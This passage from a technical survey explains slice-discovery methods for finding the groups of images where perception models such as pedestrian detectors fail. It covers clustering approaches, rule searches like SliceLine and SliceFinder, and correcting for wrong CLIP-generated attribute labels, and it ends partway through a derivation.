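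InfEmbed, the method in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, compares test examples by how training examples influence them. The influence of a training example on a test example is an estimate of how much the test example's loss would change if developers retrained the model without the training example. InfEmbed gives each example a short list of numbers such that the dot product of two lists equals the influence between the examples. It then clusters the test examples with K-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of $K$ centres.

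If only the last layer of the model counts, the similarity between two examples is

$$(y - p)\cdot(y' - p') \;\times\; x \cdot x'$$

where $x$ is the last-layer representation, $p$ lists the predicted probabilities of the classes, and $y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a classifier gives two pedestrians a 10% probability of being pedestrians and a 90% probability of being background. The first factor is then 1.62. If the classifier instead gives one of them a 95% probability of being a pedestrian, the factor falls to 0.09. Errors therefore tend to group with similar errors, and the user has no weight like $\gamma$ to tune. In return, InfEmbed needs the model's parameters and its training data, which a vehicle maker may not have for a perception model bought from a supplier. Domino needs only the model's predictions.

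*CB-SLICE* applies to classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as wing colour, and then derive the class from them. It clusters the errors by which concepts the classifier got wrong. This ties each slice to a specific fault, but most driving detectors have no layer that predicts concepts.

Yu and colleagues measure closeness through chains of neighbours. They link each unit to its $k$ nearest neighbours in embedding space and set $q_{ij} = 1$ if unit $j$ is one of the nearest neighbours of unit $i$, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice $S$ is

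$$MC(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i,j \in S} q_{ij}$$

One way to score a slice is to count how many of each member's nearest neighbours also belong to the slice, then average the counts. A long or curved slice can still score well. For example, images of pedestrians who are progressively more hidden might form a curve in embedding space, with its two ends far apart but each image close to the next. Under a measure based on distance from the centre, that group would count as scattered.

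Yu and colleagues compared their compactness measure with variance on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits with labelled attributes. When they narrowed a group by hair colour or gender, compactness always rose, as it should for a more specific group. Variance sometimes rose too, which would wrongly suggest that the narrower group was less coherent.

Their search algorithm, MCSD, gives each unit a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

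$$\max_{w} \;\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on unit $i$. A larger $\lambda$ favours compactness over error, much as a smaller $\gamma$ does in Domino. MCSD then returns the share $\alpha$ of units with the highest weights. The user has to choose that share in advance, and the algorithm returns a slice of that size even if the real weak group is much smaller. To find more slices, the user removes the first one from the data and runs the search again.

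### Recovering slices that are known to exist

To compare methods, Eyuboglu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,235 settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting has a dataset, a trained classifier and at least one weak slice known in advance. They created the weak slices in three ways:

- For rare slices, they left only a few examples of a subgroup in the training data.
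- For correlation slices, they made the class coincide with something irrelevant, so that the classifier learned to rely on it.
- For noisy-label slices, they gave a subgroup more wrong labels than the rest.

In 2022, Domino recovered 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In tests on photographs, it also ranked the correct name or a synonym first for 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on their type.

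With the same clustering algorithm, CLIP embeddings of photographs scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than embeddings from the last layer of the classifier under test. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a classifier that relies on an irrelevant feature also encodes that feature in its last layer.

On correlation slices, a much simpler method that sorts images into the cells of the confusion matrix and uses no embeddings beat Domino's clustering. For example, if a classifier has learned to recognise birds by the sky behind them, most of its false positives will be pictures of sky without birds, so the false-positive cell is already the slice. This check is worth running before any clustering.

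Yu and colleagues later tested four methods on 886 publicly available settings from the same benchmark, scoring each method by its precision in the top ten.

| | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD did best on every slice type, but on correlation slices fewer than half of its top ten images were correct on average. It also had the highest manifold compactness, but this is weaker evidence than the precision figures because MCSD optimises compactness directly. The precision figures rely on slices defined without using compactness.

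These scores aren't comparable with the 36% above, which is the share of slices recovered rather than an average precision. Both results come from settings where a weak slice was certain to exist. An engineer with a new detector can't be sure that it has one, and such methods also report false slices in tests with known weaknesses.

Yu and colleagues also tested MCSD on driving data. They trained the detector YOLOv7 on part of BDD100K and searched for weak slices. For pedestrians, MCSD found a slice with an average precision of 53.8, compared with 71.4 overall, and the sampled images were all taken at night. This shows that the method can recover a real driving condition without using labels for it, although an engineer could have found this slice without clustering because BDD100K includes time-of-day labels.

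For traffic lights, which slice is more useful depends on what the user wants. The model's average precision was 46.3 on Spotlight's slice and 57.3 on MCSD's, compared with 69.2 overall. But MCSD's slice was more compact (4.78 against 2.61), and its sampled images were again all taken at night. Yu and colleagues prefer the more coherent slice as long as the model does clearly worse on it than overall. A safety engineer might also want to know about Spotlight's slice, even if it takes longer to interpret.

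### Clustering failures in automotive systems

Researchers at the University of Luxembourg developed two methods for automotive perception, HUDD and SAFE, that cluster only the images on which a model fails. An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster to identify the cause of the failures. A later tool, SEDE, partly automates this step.

HUDD groups failing images by how much each neuron contributed to the network's output. It calculates these contributions by working backwards from the output, which produces a heatmap of neuron relevance for every layer. For each layer separately, it measures the distance between two images as the Euclidean distance between their heatmaps and repeatedly merges the closest groups. It then keeps the layer whose clusters are tightest. Images that look different can therefore end up in the same cluster if the network relied on similar neurons.

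SAFE groups failures by how the images look. It computes visual features with VGG-16, a network trained on everyday photographs, then reduces their number of dimensions and clusters them with the DBSCAN algorithm. A point is a core point if it has enough neighbours within a set distance. DBSCAN puts core points within that distance of each other in the same cluster, along with their neighbours, and treats isolated points as noise. The clusters can have any shape, and users don't have to choose how many there are in advance.

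*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compares 99 combinations of features, dimensionality reduction and clustering, including variants of both methods. Four of the six test models do in-car sensing, using simulated images to detect gaze direction, drowsiness, head pose and unattended children. The other two use real road images to predict the steering angle and the positions of other cars.

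To know the cause of each failure, they took images that a model handled correctly and altered them until it failed, for example by adding blur, darkness or noise, or by drawing a mask over a driver's face. They then measured the purity and coverage of the clusters. Purity is the share of a cluster's images that have the same cause of failure, averaged over the clusters. Coverage is the share of causes that account for at least 90% of the images in some cluster. Only the three combinations below scored above 90% on both measures, and all of them used UMAP and DBSCAN.

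| Visual features from | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| Inception-V3 | 90.7% | 100% |

Attaoui and colleagues recommend VGG-16, mainly because it was the most robust when some causes were rare. K-means did worse than DBSCAN in many combinations because it favours rounded clusters. Heatmaps also did worse than visual features in this test, probably because blur or darkness changes the whole image, while a heatmap shows which parts influenced the output, so two blurred faces can have quite different heatmaps.

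These figures are probably better than an engineer would get with road data. Blur, noise and darkness change the whole image uniformly, so general visual features can separate them easily. Partly hidden pedestrians may have little in common visually except that part of each is missing. In the main test, each model also had equal numbers of images for each planted cause. When Attaoui and colleagues varied the numbers, the VGG-16 combination covered all the frequent causes but only 85% of those that made up less than 18% of the failing images. No combination did well on causes below 5%.

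Purity and coverage also don't measure how many clusters an engineer has to inspect. A method can split one cause into 20 small clusters that are each perfectly pure.

A separate test used failures that nobody had planted. It included only the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose models, because the simulator settings for their images suggested likely causes, such as a gaze angle close to the border between two classes. The VGG-16 combination covered all of these causes with a purity of 87%. HUDD heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN gave purer clusters (92%) but covered only 91% of the causes. This supports the main result, although coverage was easier to achieve in this test because a cause only had to be the most common one in a cluster.

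In VISLIX, Yan and colleagues cluster the individual errors of street-scene detectors instead of whole images. They take the embeddings of missed objects and false detections, computed from each object and its surroundings, and use UMAP to reduce each embedding to ten numbers. They then cluster the results with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that can find both dense and sparse clusters because it doesn't rely on a single distance threshold. HDBSCAN also leaves out isolated errors, which helps an engineer concentrate on recurring ones.

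VISLIX then adds nearby correct detections to the slice, as in the search for snow. It measures the distance from each error in the cluster to the nearest other error in the cluster and averages these distances. A correct detection is close enough to include if its distance to any of the errors is below this average. VISLIX can then estimate precision and recall for the slice and highlight the lowest values.

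The performance estimate depends on how tightly the errors are packed. A tight cluster has a short cut-off distance, so few correct detections qualify and the model could look much worse than it would in a looser cluster. The estimates are mainly useful for deciding which slice to inspect first.

Companies that build vehicles are also interested in these methods. A 2025 patent from GM Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, is evidence that the company designed a slice discovery system, but not that it used one.

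### A comparison with slices built from true labels

Tests with planted weaknesses show whether a method can find weaknesses that are easy to define. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran a less artificial test on CelebA. The model had to recognise a "person" in 202,599 portraits and failed on 5.6% of them. Because people had labelled the attributes in these portraits, the researchers could search combinations of true labels for the groups on which the model performed worst.

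The five highest-ranked groups all consisted of people wearing hats who shared a second attribute. For instance, the model missed 69% of women in hats. It often classified portraits of hat wearers as "artifact", probably because it treated the hat as the main object.

They then ran Domino, Spotlight and the SVM method and compared the top slice from each with these five groups. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. The index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no images in common.

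| | Images in top slice | Miss rate | Overlap with the five groups | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 61.8% | 0.13–0.24 | 64% |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 91.8% | 0.31–0.32 | 33% |
| SVM directions | 2,642 | 43.0% | 0.11–0.16 | 24% |

The last figure for the SVM method doesn't fit the others. A miss rate of 43% among 2,642 images gives about 1,135 misses, which is only 10% of the total.

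All three slices have far higher miss rates than the dataset as a whole, but they overlap little with the labelled groups. Coherence is most doubtful for Domino's slice, because one recognisable condition is unlikely to explain 64% of a model's misses. The slice probably combines several unrelated kinds of failure, and it comes close to the trivial solution of collecting everything the model got wrong. A smaller $\gamma$ might have produced a narrower slice, since a large $\gamma$ rewards grouping errors together even when they look different.

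However, the Jaccard index makes the slices look less coherent than they are, because it also penalises differences in size. One of the five groups contains 9,795 people who wear hats and aren't bald. Even if all 4,050 images in Spotlight's slice belonged to that group, the index would only be 0.41. The actual value of 0.31 implies about 3,280 shared images, so at least 81% of Spotlight's slice shows people in hats. The same calculation gives about 65% for the SVM method and 36% for Domino. The group makes up less than 5% of the dataset, so all three methods partly found the hat problem, and Spotlight found it rather well.

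Even when a slice consists mostly of one kind of image, a person may not recognise what that is. Gannamaneni and colleagues looked at sample images and found it hard to say what distinguished any of the three slices from the rest of the data. Domino's descriptions were too generic to help, and Spotlight provides none. Only the SVM method's description mentioned hats. Their test covered just the top slice from each method on one set of portraits, and they were comparing these methods with their own.

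A slice that overlaps little with the labelled groups may also be a hidden slice, a weakness that nobody listed. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to find such slices is an advantage over their own method, which searches only predefined attributes. D'Eon and colleagues give an example from a model that guessed gender from photographs of faces. Spotlight picked out faces in profile and faces that were shadowed or obscured, although the dataset had labels only for age, race and gender.

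This defence works when someone can see what the images have in common, as with the faces in profile. For the 64% of misses in Domino's slice, the overlap figures don't show whether the misses share an unlisted condition or are a mixture of unrelated errors. To test for a shared condition, an engineer would have to propose one, collect new images that fit it, including ones the model gets right, and measure the miss rate on them.

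## Finding slices by searching combinations of attributes

Clustering returns a group of images, and someone must then work out what they share. If each evaluation unit already has a row of attributes, a program can search for the description directly. It treats a slice as a rule that joins conditions with "and", such as "night and occluded", and looks for the rules that select the groups on which the model performs worst. The attributes can come from a dataset's labels or, if they are unlabelled, from a vision-language model.

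### Scoring a rule

Each extra condition makes a group smaller, and small groups easily reach extreme error rates by chance. A search that ranked rules by error rate alone would mostly return a few unlucky pedestrians. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, therefore weigh the error rate against the size of the slice:

$$\text{score}(S) = \alpha\left(\frac{e_S}{e_D} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{|D|}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

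Here $e_S$ and $e_D$ are the error rates of the slice and the whole dataset, and $|S|$ and $|D|$ are their sizes. The first term is the slice's excess error relative to the overall rate. The second is a penalty that grows as the slice shrinks. The user sets the balance between the two terms with $\alpha$. The whole dataset always scores 0, and SliceLine returns only slices that score higher.

Suppose a detector misses 120 of 2,000 pedestrians (6%), but 20% of the 200 who are occluded at night. With $\alpha = 0.95$, this slice scores 0.95 × 2.33 − 0.05 × 9 = 1.77. The table compares this scoring rule with three related ones.

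| Rule | Pedestrians | Miss rate | Score, α = 0.99 | Score, α = 0.95 | Score, α = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 800 | 9% | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Occluded | 500 | 12% | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Night and occluded | 200 | 20% | 2.22 | 1.77 | 0.07 |
| Night, occluded and a child | 20 | 40% | 4.62 | 0.43 | −15.27 |

At $\alpha = 0.95$, the slice of children scores only slightly higher than the broad "night" slice, although its miss rate is more than four times as high. At 0.99 it ranks first, and at 0.80 it drops out and "occluded" ranks first. The children and "night and occluded" slices swap places at about 0.964, so a small change in $\alpha$ can change which slice an engineer sees first.

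Sagadeeva and Boehm describe $\alpha = 0.5$ as the setting that balances error and size, but no slice can score above zero there. This is easier to see if we write $f$ for the slice's share of all errors and rearrange the score:

$$\text{score}(S) = \frac{|D|}{|S|}\big[\alpha f - (1-\alpha)\big] - (2\alpha - 1)$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the bracket equals $(f-1)/2$, which is never positive because $f$, the slice's share of all errors, can't exceed 1. When $\alpha$ is above 0.5, a slice can score above zero only if $f$ is greater than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 5.3% at $\alpha = 0.95$ and 1.0% at $\alpha = 0.99$.

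This hidden threshold matters for rare conditions. Suppose a detector misses 1,200 of 20,000 pedestrians, including all 50 wheelchair users in the set. Those 50 make up 4.2% of the misses, so the slice scores −5.1 at $\alpha = 0.95$ even though its miss rate is 100%. At 0.99 it scores 11.5. An engineer who cares about rare conditions should probably run the search at several values of $\alpha$, although the higher values will also return more small slices that arose by chance.

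### Searching one level at a time

SliceLine starts with short rules and lengthens them:

1. It scores every single condition, such as "night" or "occluded", and drops those that match too few units.
2. It joins the surviving conditions into pairs and scores the pairs.
3. It joins pairs that share a condition into rules with three conditions, and continues in the same way.
4. After each level it updates a list of the $K$ best slices. It stops when no candidates remain or when it reaches a depth that the user has set.

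The default minimum size is 32 units or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. With 2,000 pedestrians, this excludes the 20 children. Sagadeeva and Boehm used only the 1% rule in their experiments, which would set the minimum at exactly 20 and include the children. In the wheelchair example, the minimum is 200 people under either rule, so the engineer would have to lower it as well as raise $\alpha$.

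SliceLine avoids scoring every rule by skipping branches that can't lead to a good slice. Adding a condition can only remove units, so neither the size of the slice nor its number of misses can rise. The miss rate can rise, though, so a mediocre rule may still have an excellent extension. SliceLine therefore calculates the best score that any extension could reach.

For example, suppose a rule covers eight of the 120 misses and the minimum slice size is 20. The best possible extension would keep all eight misses in a group of 20, which scores 0.43 at $\alpha = 0.95$. If the list already holds $K$ slices with higher scores, the search can skip every extension of the rule. A rule that covers six or fewer misses can't lead to a positive score. A rule with three conditions has three parent pairs, each of which limits its score, and SliceLine applies the lowest limit.

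Pruning (skipping branches in this way) still gives the exact top $K$ slices for the chosen score, minimum size and depth, and it can save a lot of computation. Sagadeeva and Boehm tested the search on a table of 397 salaries with its rows and columns duplicated. Without pruning or the removal of duplicate rules, it ran out of memory after four levels. They also ran SliceLine on 192 million rows of advertising data with about 75.6 million possible single conditions. Only 209 of these conditions met the minimum size, and the search reached rules with six conditions in 42 minutes on a computer cluster.

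How much the size limit reduces the search depends on the data. If several attributes nearly always occur together, a long rule can match almost as many units as a short one, so the limit excludes few rules. Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four levels on two datasets of this kind. Driving data is likely to have the same problem, since night, headlights and low image contrast often occur together.

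### How depth multiplies the rules

The number of possible rules rises quickly with depth, while the number of units per rule falls. The table assumes ten attributes with four values each and 2,000 pedestrians.

| Conditions in the rule | Possible rules | Average pedestrians per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 500 |
| 2 | 720 | 125 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 31 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 8 |

The average rule with three conditions matches slightly fewer pedestrians than SliceLine's default minimum slice size. Real attribute values are unevenly distributed, so some longer rules will match many more pedestrians, but most will match very few. For a test set of this size, a lack of data usually limits the number of conditions before computing time does.

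### Cutting distance into ranges

Engineers cut continuous attributes into ranges before the search because a rule such as "distance = 43.7 metres" would match almost no pedestrians. Sagadeeva and Boehm used ten ranges of equal width. Gannamaneni and colleagues instead grouped pedestrians by size into ten ranges with equal numbers in each. Ranges of equal width are easier to read but can leave very few units in the outer ranges. Equal counts avoid this, but the last range may then stretch from moderately to extremely distant pedestrians.

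The choice of boundaries can change the result considerably. Suppose a detector misses 4% of the 1,800 pedestrians within 50 metres and 24% of the 200 beyond. The overall miss rate is again 6%, and 200 of the pedestrians stand between 40 and 50 metres away. These are the scores at $\alpha = 0.95$ for different ways of cutting the same data:

| Range | Pedestrians | Miss rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
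| Beyond 50 m | 200 | 24% | 2.40 |
| Beyond 40 m | 400 | 14% | 1.07 |
| 50–60 m | 100 | 24% | 1.90 |
| 60–70 m | 50 | 24% | 0.90 |
| 70–80 m | 25 | 24% | −1.10 |

Dividing pedestrians by distance at 40 metres groups some whom the detector handles well with those it handles poorly. Using ten-metre ranges splits one weakness into several slices, and the search discards the more distant ones because they contain too few pedestrians. An engineer who read only the results could wrongly conclude that the detector improves beyond 70 metres.

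SliceLine can't fix this by merging neighbouring ranges, because a rule may contain only one value of each attribute. Adding overlapping yes-or-no attributes, such as "beyond 30 metres" and "beyond 50 metres", lets the search choose a boundary, but these attributes are strongly correlated, which makes pruning less effective. A decision tree can choose its own boundaries, and SliceFinder offers one as an alternative to its main search.

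### SliceFinder and subgroup discovery

SliceFinder, the older system, stops lengthening a rule once it has found a problem. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, compare each slice $S$ with the rest of the data, $S'$, and measure the gap as an effect size:

$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\ell_S - \ell_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the average loss and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the loss within each group. A slice counts as problematic if $\phi$ reaches a user-set threshold and the gap is statistically significant after correcting for the number of rules tested. SliceFinder ranks rules by fewest conditions, then by largest slice, then by largest effect. It doesn't extend a rule that has already qualified, because adding conditions would make the slice smaller and harder to interpret.

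In the example with 2,000 pedestrians, the effect size is 0.20 for "night", 0.30 for "occluded" and 0.49 for "night and occluded". With a threshold of 0.4, SliceFinder rejects both single conditions, extends them and finds the pair. With a threshold of 0.2, it reports the two single conditions and never tests the pair. Lowering the threshold to catch more problems can therefore hide a more severe one. Sagadeeva and Boehm raise this objection, which is serious for safety work because an engineer often needs to know which part of "night" causes the trouble. Chung and colleagues partly address it with a slider that lets the user change the threshold and look again.

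The decision-tree version divides the data into groups that don't overlap, so if it splits first on time of day, it can't return "occluded" as a rule on its own. Chung and colleagues planted weak slices in synthetic data and census records by randomly flipping labels. The main search recovered these slices more accurately than the tree did, and both beat K-means clustering, whose clusters had an average effect size of around zero on the census data. The comparison puts clustering at a disadvantage because K-means ignored the model's errors, which methods such as Domino take into account.

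Later systems search differently. *AutoSlicer* (2022) also skips extensions of slices it has already flagged, but extends the others in order of statistical significance rather than level by level. *Divisi* (2025) criticises algorithms designed to run once with one fixed criterion, because analysts often refine what they are looking for as they go. It lets them weigh several criteria and choose how deeply to search, but its results are approximate.

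All of these methods resemble subgroup discovery, a branch of data mining that looks for describable subsets in which some target variable is unusual. As *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) explains, the traditional version returns the $k$ best subsets according to a measure that combines their size with their deviation from the whole dataset. The standard measure is weighted relative accuracy:

$$\text{WRAcc}(S) = \frac{|S|}{|D|}\,(e_S - e_D)$$

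Multiplying this by the size of the dataset gives the number of misses in the slice beyond what the overall rate would predict. At the overall rate of 6%, the model would miss 30 of the 500 occluded pedestrians, but it misses 60, so the excess is 30.

| Rule | SliceLine score (α = 0.95) | SliceFinder effect size | Excess misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.40 | 0.20 | 24 |
| Occluded | 0.80 | 0.30 | 30 |
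| Night and occluded | 1.77 | 0.49 | 28 |
| Night, occluded and a child | 0.43 | 0.90 | 6.8 |

A different rule scores highest on each measure. The excess-misses measure suits an engineer who wants to reduce total errors, and it has no $\alpha$ to tune. But it is poor at identifying severe failures in rare conditions, because a small slice can't contribute many misses.

The top $k$ rules also tend to overlap. "Occluded" and "night and occluded" share 200 pedestrians, and in the earlier test on celebrity portraits the five worst rules all involved hats. *Robust subgroup discovery* instead searches for an ordered list of subsets that describe different regions of the data, so an engineer would have fewer variants of the same finding to read.

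### Rules for missed pedestrians

Gannamaneni and colleagues applied SliceLine to pedestrians in driving data. On BDD100K they described each person by gender, skin colour, age, clothing colour, blur, occlusion and box size. On Cityscapes they used the same attributes except occlusion. They set $\alpha$ to 0.95 and limited each slice to at most two conditions. Each slice had to contain at least 1% of the data and have an error rate at least 1.5 times the overall rate.

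Six yes-or-no attributes and ten size groups give only 202 possible rules for BDD100K, so all of them could be scored without pruning. The table shows the largest and the worst of the top five slices for each model, after a correction for wrong attribute labels.

| Model and dataset | Overall failure rate | Largest slice | Worst slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN detector, BDD100K | 5.7% | 12.6% failures, 34% of pedestrians | 22.1% failures, 14% of pedestrians |
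| SETR segmentation model, Cityscapes | 1.5% | 5.9% failures, 13% of pedestrians | 10.5% failures, 9% of pedestrians |

If the corrected rates are right, the worst BDD100K slice contains about 55% of the detector's misses but only 14% of the pedestrians. The slice also has a description that an engineer can read.

The cause is less certain. Skin colour and clothing colour kept appearing in the rules for both datasets, together with occlusion. Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that BDD100K contains many night scenes and that Cityscapes is rather grey. However, their attributes described only the pedestrian, so the search couldn't return "night", even though BDD100K records the time of day. A rule about dark clothing may therefore partly reflect poor light. Adding time of day to the table would let the search compare dark clothing by day with dark clothing at night, if both groups are large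 enough.

Other causes may be missing from any table of recorded attributes. In *Causal Scene BERT*, Resnick, Litany and colleagues (2022) instead looked for difficult groups by intervening on driving scenes, which gives better evidence about causes than a rule does. They confirmed that the groups were hard for an object detector and found that retraining on data from these groups helped far more than adding ordinary data.

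### Rules that involve several objects

A table with one row per pedestrian cannot easily describe the rest of the scene. Inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that produces logical rules, can use facts about every object in an image. The user supplies positive examples, negative examples and background facts, and the program searches for rules that cover the positives but not the negatives.

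Collevati, Eiter and Higuera, in *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, treat the images a model gets wrong as the positive examples. One of their rules is

$$\text{hard}(V_0) \leftarrow \text{contains}(V_0, V_1) \wedge \text{utility bike}(V_1) \wedge \text{north}(V_1)$$

One rule classifies image $V_0$ as hard if it contains an object $V_1$ that is a utility bike facing north. Because the rule uses variables, it can refer to more than one object. Another rule picked out images with a utility bike facing southeast and a small metal object. Some of the programs can also learn exceptions, such as "not large".

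In principle, such rules could also express relations that matter in traffic, such as "a bicycle next to a car". Collevati and colleagues haven't implemented this yet, so their rules use only the attributes of individual objects. SliceLine can do something similar for a few relations that an engineer already suspects, if the table has a column for each, such as "within one metre of a parked car".

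They tested the method on weaknesses they had created themselves. The first dataset was Super-CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of vehicles. They made five of the 21 vehicle types rare in the 10,000 training images, so that each accounted for 0.05% of the vehicles. Each rare type closely resembled a common one, as a utility bike resembles a mountain bike. They then trained YOLOv5 detectors with different ways of grouping the types into classes.

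When similar object types shared a class, the detectors found 100% of the objects in every class. When similar types were in different classes, recall (the share of objects found and classified correctly) fell to between 80% and 95% in nine classes. So the detectors failed because a type was rare and they also had to tell it apart from a common lookalike.

Collevati and colleagues ran three rule-learning programs on these nine classes. FOLD-R++ found the rare type in all nine, while Popper missed three. FastLAS often worked, but it was sensitive to its settings and exceeded the one-hour limit on three classes when it used all the data. Across all settings, the programs produced 37 rules for motorcycles, of which 36 included the rare dirt bike type and 33 also included its north-facing orientation.

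Nobody had planted the direction, so this looks like a real discovery. But the 37 rules came from repeated runs on the same images, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Each example was a whole image with three to six vehicles, so the programs also had to identify which vehicle had caused the error.

To repair the detectors, Collevati and colleagues generated 500 new images for each rare type, following the rules, and continued training. In the hardest grouping, recall for urban bicycles rose from 80% to 94% in the first round and to 98% after a second. Recall for the other three weak classes rose from 86–92% to 96–98% in the first round.

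The second dataset contained photographs of 11 vehicle types from ImageNet, 3,634 of them for training. GPT-4.1 described each photograph in the validation set, and people corrected the descriptions. This time FastLAS found all four planted weaknesses, FOLD-R++ found three and Popper found one. FastLAS also produced the most rules, 408, compared with 90 for FOLD-R++ and 3 for Popper. After Collevati and colleagues added several hundred photographs of each rare type, overall accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.6%, but accuracy on vans fell from 88% to 85.75%.

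These gains confirm that the rules identified the right vehicles, but they are weaker evidence of how much the method would help on real driving data. The planted weaknesses were vehicle types, which the descriptions already recorded. Some types had only 27 training images, so several hundred more would probably have helped however the engineer had chosen them. Collevati and colleagues also measured the improvement on the same validation images they had used to learn the rules.

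## Labelling attributes automatically and correcting for wrong labels

A rule search needs a table of attributes, and driving datasets record few of them. BDD100K, for example, records whether a pedestrian is occluded but not what they are wearing. A vision-language model can fill in the missing columns, but some of its labels will be wrong, which distorts the error rates that the search compares. Gannamaneni and colleagues built the Systematic Weakness Detector to correct for these wrong labels. This method produced the rules for missed pedestrians in the previous section.

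### How the Systematic Weakness Detector works

The method has six steps:

1. An engineer lists the attributes and their possible values, such as "clothing colour: bright or dark".
2. A program crops each pedestrian from the images, and CLIP assigns one value of each attribute to every crop.
3. For each value, a person looks at 60 randomly drawn crops that received it and counts how many labels are right.
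4. A formula uses these counts to estimate what the error rates would be with perfect labels.
5. SliceLine searches for weak slices twice, once with the observed error rates and once with the corrected ones.
6. The program merges the two lists, removes duplicates and invalid slices, and sorts the rest by SliceLine's score.

The attributes are preset, but the weak combinations are not.

*Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets* (Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani et al., 2023) tested how well CLIP labels people using phrases such as "a photo of a young person". Using several wordings for each attribute value usually helped. On portraits, for example, it raised the precision of the label "hat" (the share of "hat" labels that are correct) from 0.35 to 0.56.

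CLIP labelled pedestrians less accurately than portraits. On 60 large crops from Cityscapes, it got gender right for 92% of people, shirt colour for 78% and trouser colour for only 48%. Its answers for shirts and trousers were strongly correlated, probably because it responded to the dominant colour in the crop. The true accuracy may be lower, because the two human observers only judged whether CLIP's answers were plausible.

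The Systematic Weakness Detector uses a larger version of CLIP and coarser values. The table shows the precision that Gannamaneni and colleagues estimated for each pair of values. The correction that follows uses the "sum minus 1" columns.

| Values | BDD100K precision | Sum minus 1 | Cityscapes precision | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult / young | 0.95 / 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.56 | 0.55 |
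| Female / male | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Bright / dark clothing | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.85 / 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Dark / white skin | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.55 / 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Blurry / not blurry | 0.71 / 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.63 / 0.95 | 0.58 |

### Deriving the correction

Take one attribute with two values, such as dark or bright clothing. Let $S$ mean that a pedestrian really wears dark clothing, and $C$ that CLIP assigned the label "dark". $\neg S$ and $\neg C$ are the opposites, and $e$ is a miss. The engineer can measure four quantities:

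- $p(e|C)$ is the miss rate among pedestrians labelled "dark".
- $p(e|\neg C)$ is the miss rate among pedestrians labelled "bright".
- $p_C$ is the precision of the label "dark".
- $p_{\neg C}$ is the precision of the label "bright".

The goal is $p(e|S)$, the miss rate among pedestrians who really wear dark clothing.

Each labelled group is a mixture of people in dark and bright clothing. Now assume that, among people in dark clothing, the detector misses those with a wrong label as often as those with a right one, and that the same holds among people in bright clothing. This is the independence assumption. It gives two equations:

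$$p(e|C) = p_C\, p(e|S) + (1-p_C)\, p(e|\neg S)$$

$$p(e|\neg C) = (1-p_{\neg C})\, p(e|S) + p_{\neg C}\, p(e|\neg S)$$

Multiplying the first by $p_{\neg C}$ and the second by $1-p_C$, then subtracting, removes $p(e|\neg S)$ and leaves

$$p(e|S) = \frac{p(e|C)\,p_{\neg C} + p(e|\neg C)\,(p_C - 1)}{p_C + p_{\neg C} - 1}$$

Suppose a detector misses 12% of pedestrians in dark clothing and 4% of those in bright clothing. If the labels' precision is 0.8 for "dark" and 0.7 for "bright", the observed miss rates are 10.4% and 6.4%. The formula recovers the true rate for dark clothing: (0.104 × 0.7 − 0.064 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 12%.

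Wrong labels have halved the gap between the groups, from 8 percentage points to 4. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows why:

$$p(e|C) - p(e|\neg C) = (p_C + p_{\neg C} - 1)\,\big[p(e|S) - p(e|\neg S)\big]$$

The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the denominator, which is 0.5 here. The correction divides by the same number, which restores the true gap but also magnifies any measurement error.

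If the denominator is zero, both labelled groups contain the same share of people in dark clothing. The label then carries no information about clothing, so no calculation can recover the true miss rate. When the denominator is close to zero, the result is mostly magnified noise, so the method discards the slice as invalid.

Checking 60 crops for every pair of values would take too long, so for rules with two conditions, Gannamaneni and colleagues combine the precision estimates for the single values. This adds the assumption that CLIP's mistakes on one attribute are unrelated to its mistakes on the other. It also multiplies the denominators, which on BDD100K are 0.19 for "not blurry" and 0.57 for "dark clothing", giving 0.11 for the pair.

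### When the independence assumption fails

CLIP and the detector look at the same pixels, so darkness, occlusion or low resolution can mislead both at once. Gannamaneni and colleagues found in their own experiments that independence doesn't always hold. They therefore also give an exact formula, which adds two terms to the estimate above:

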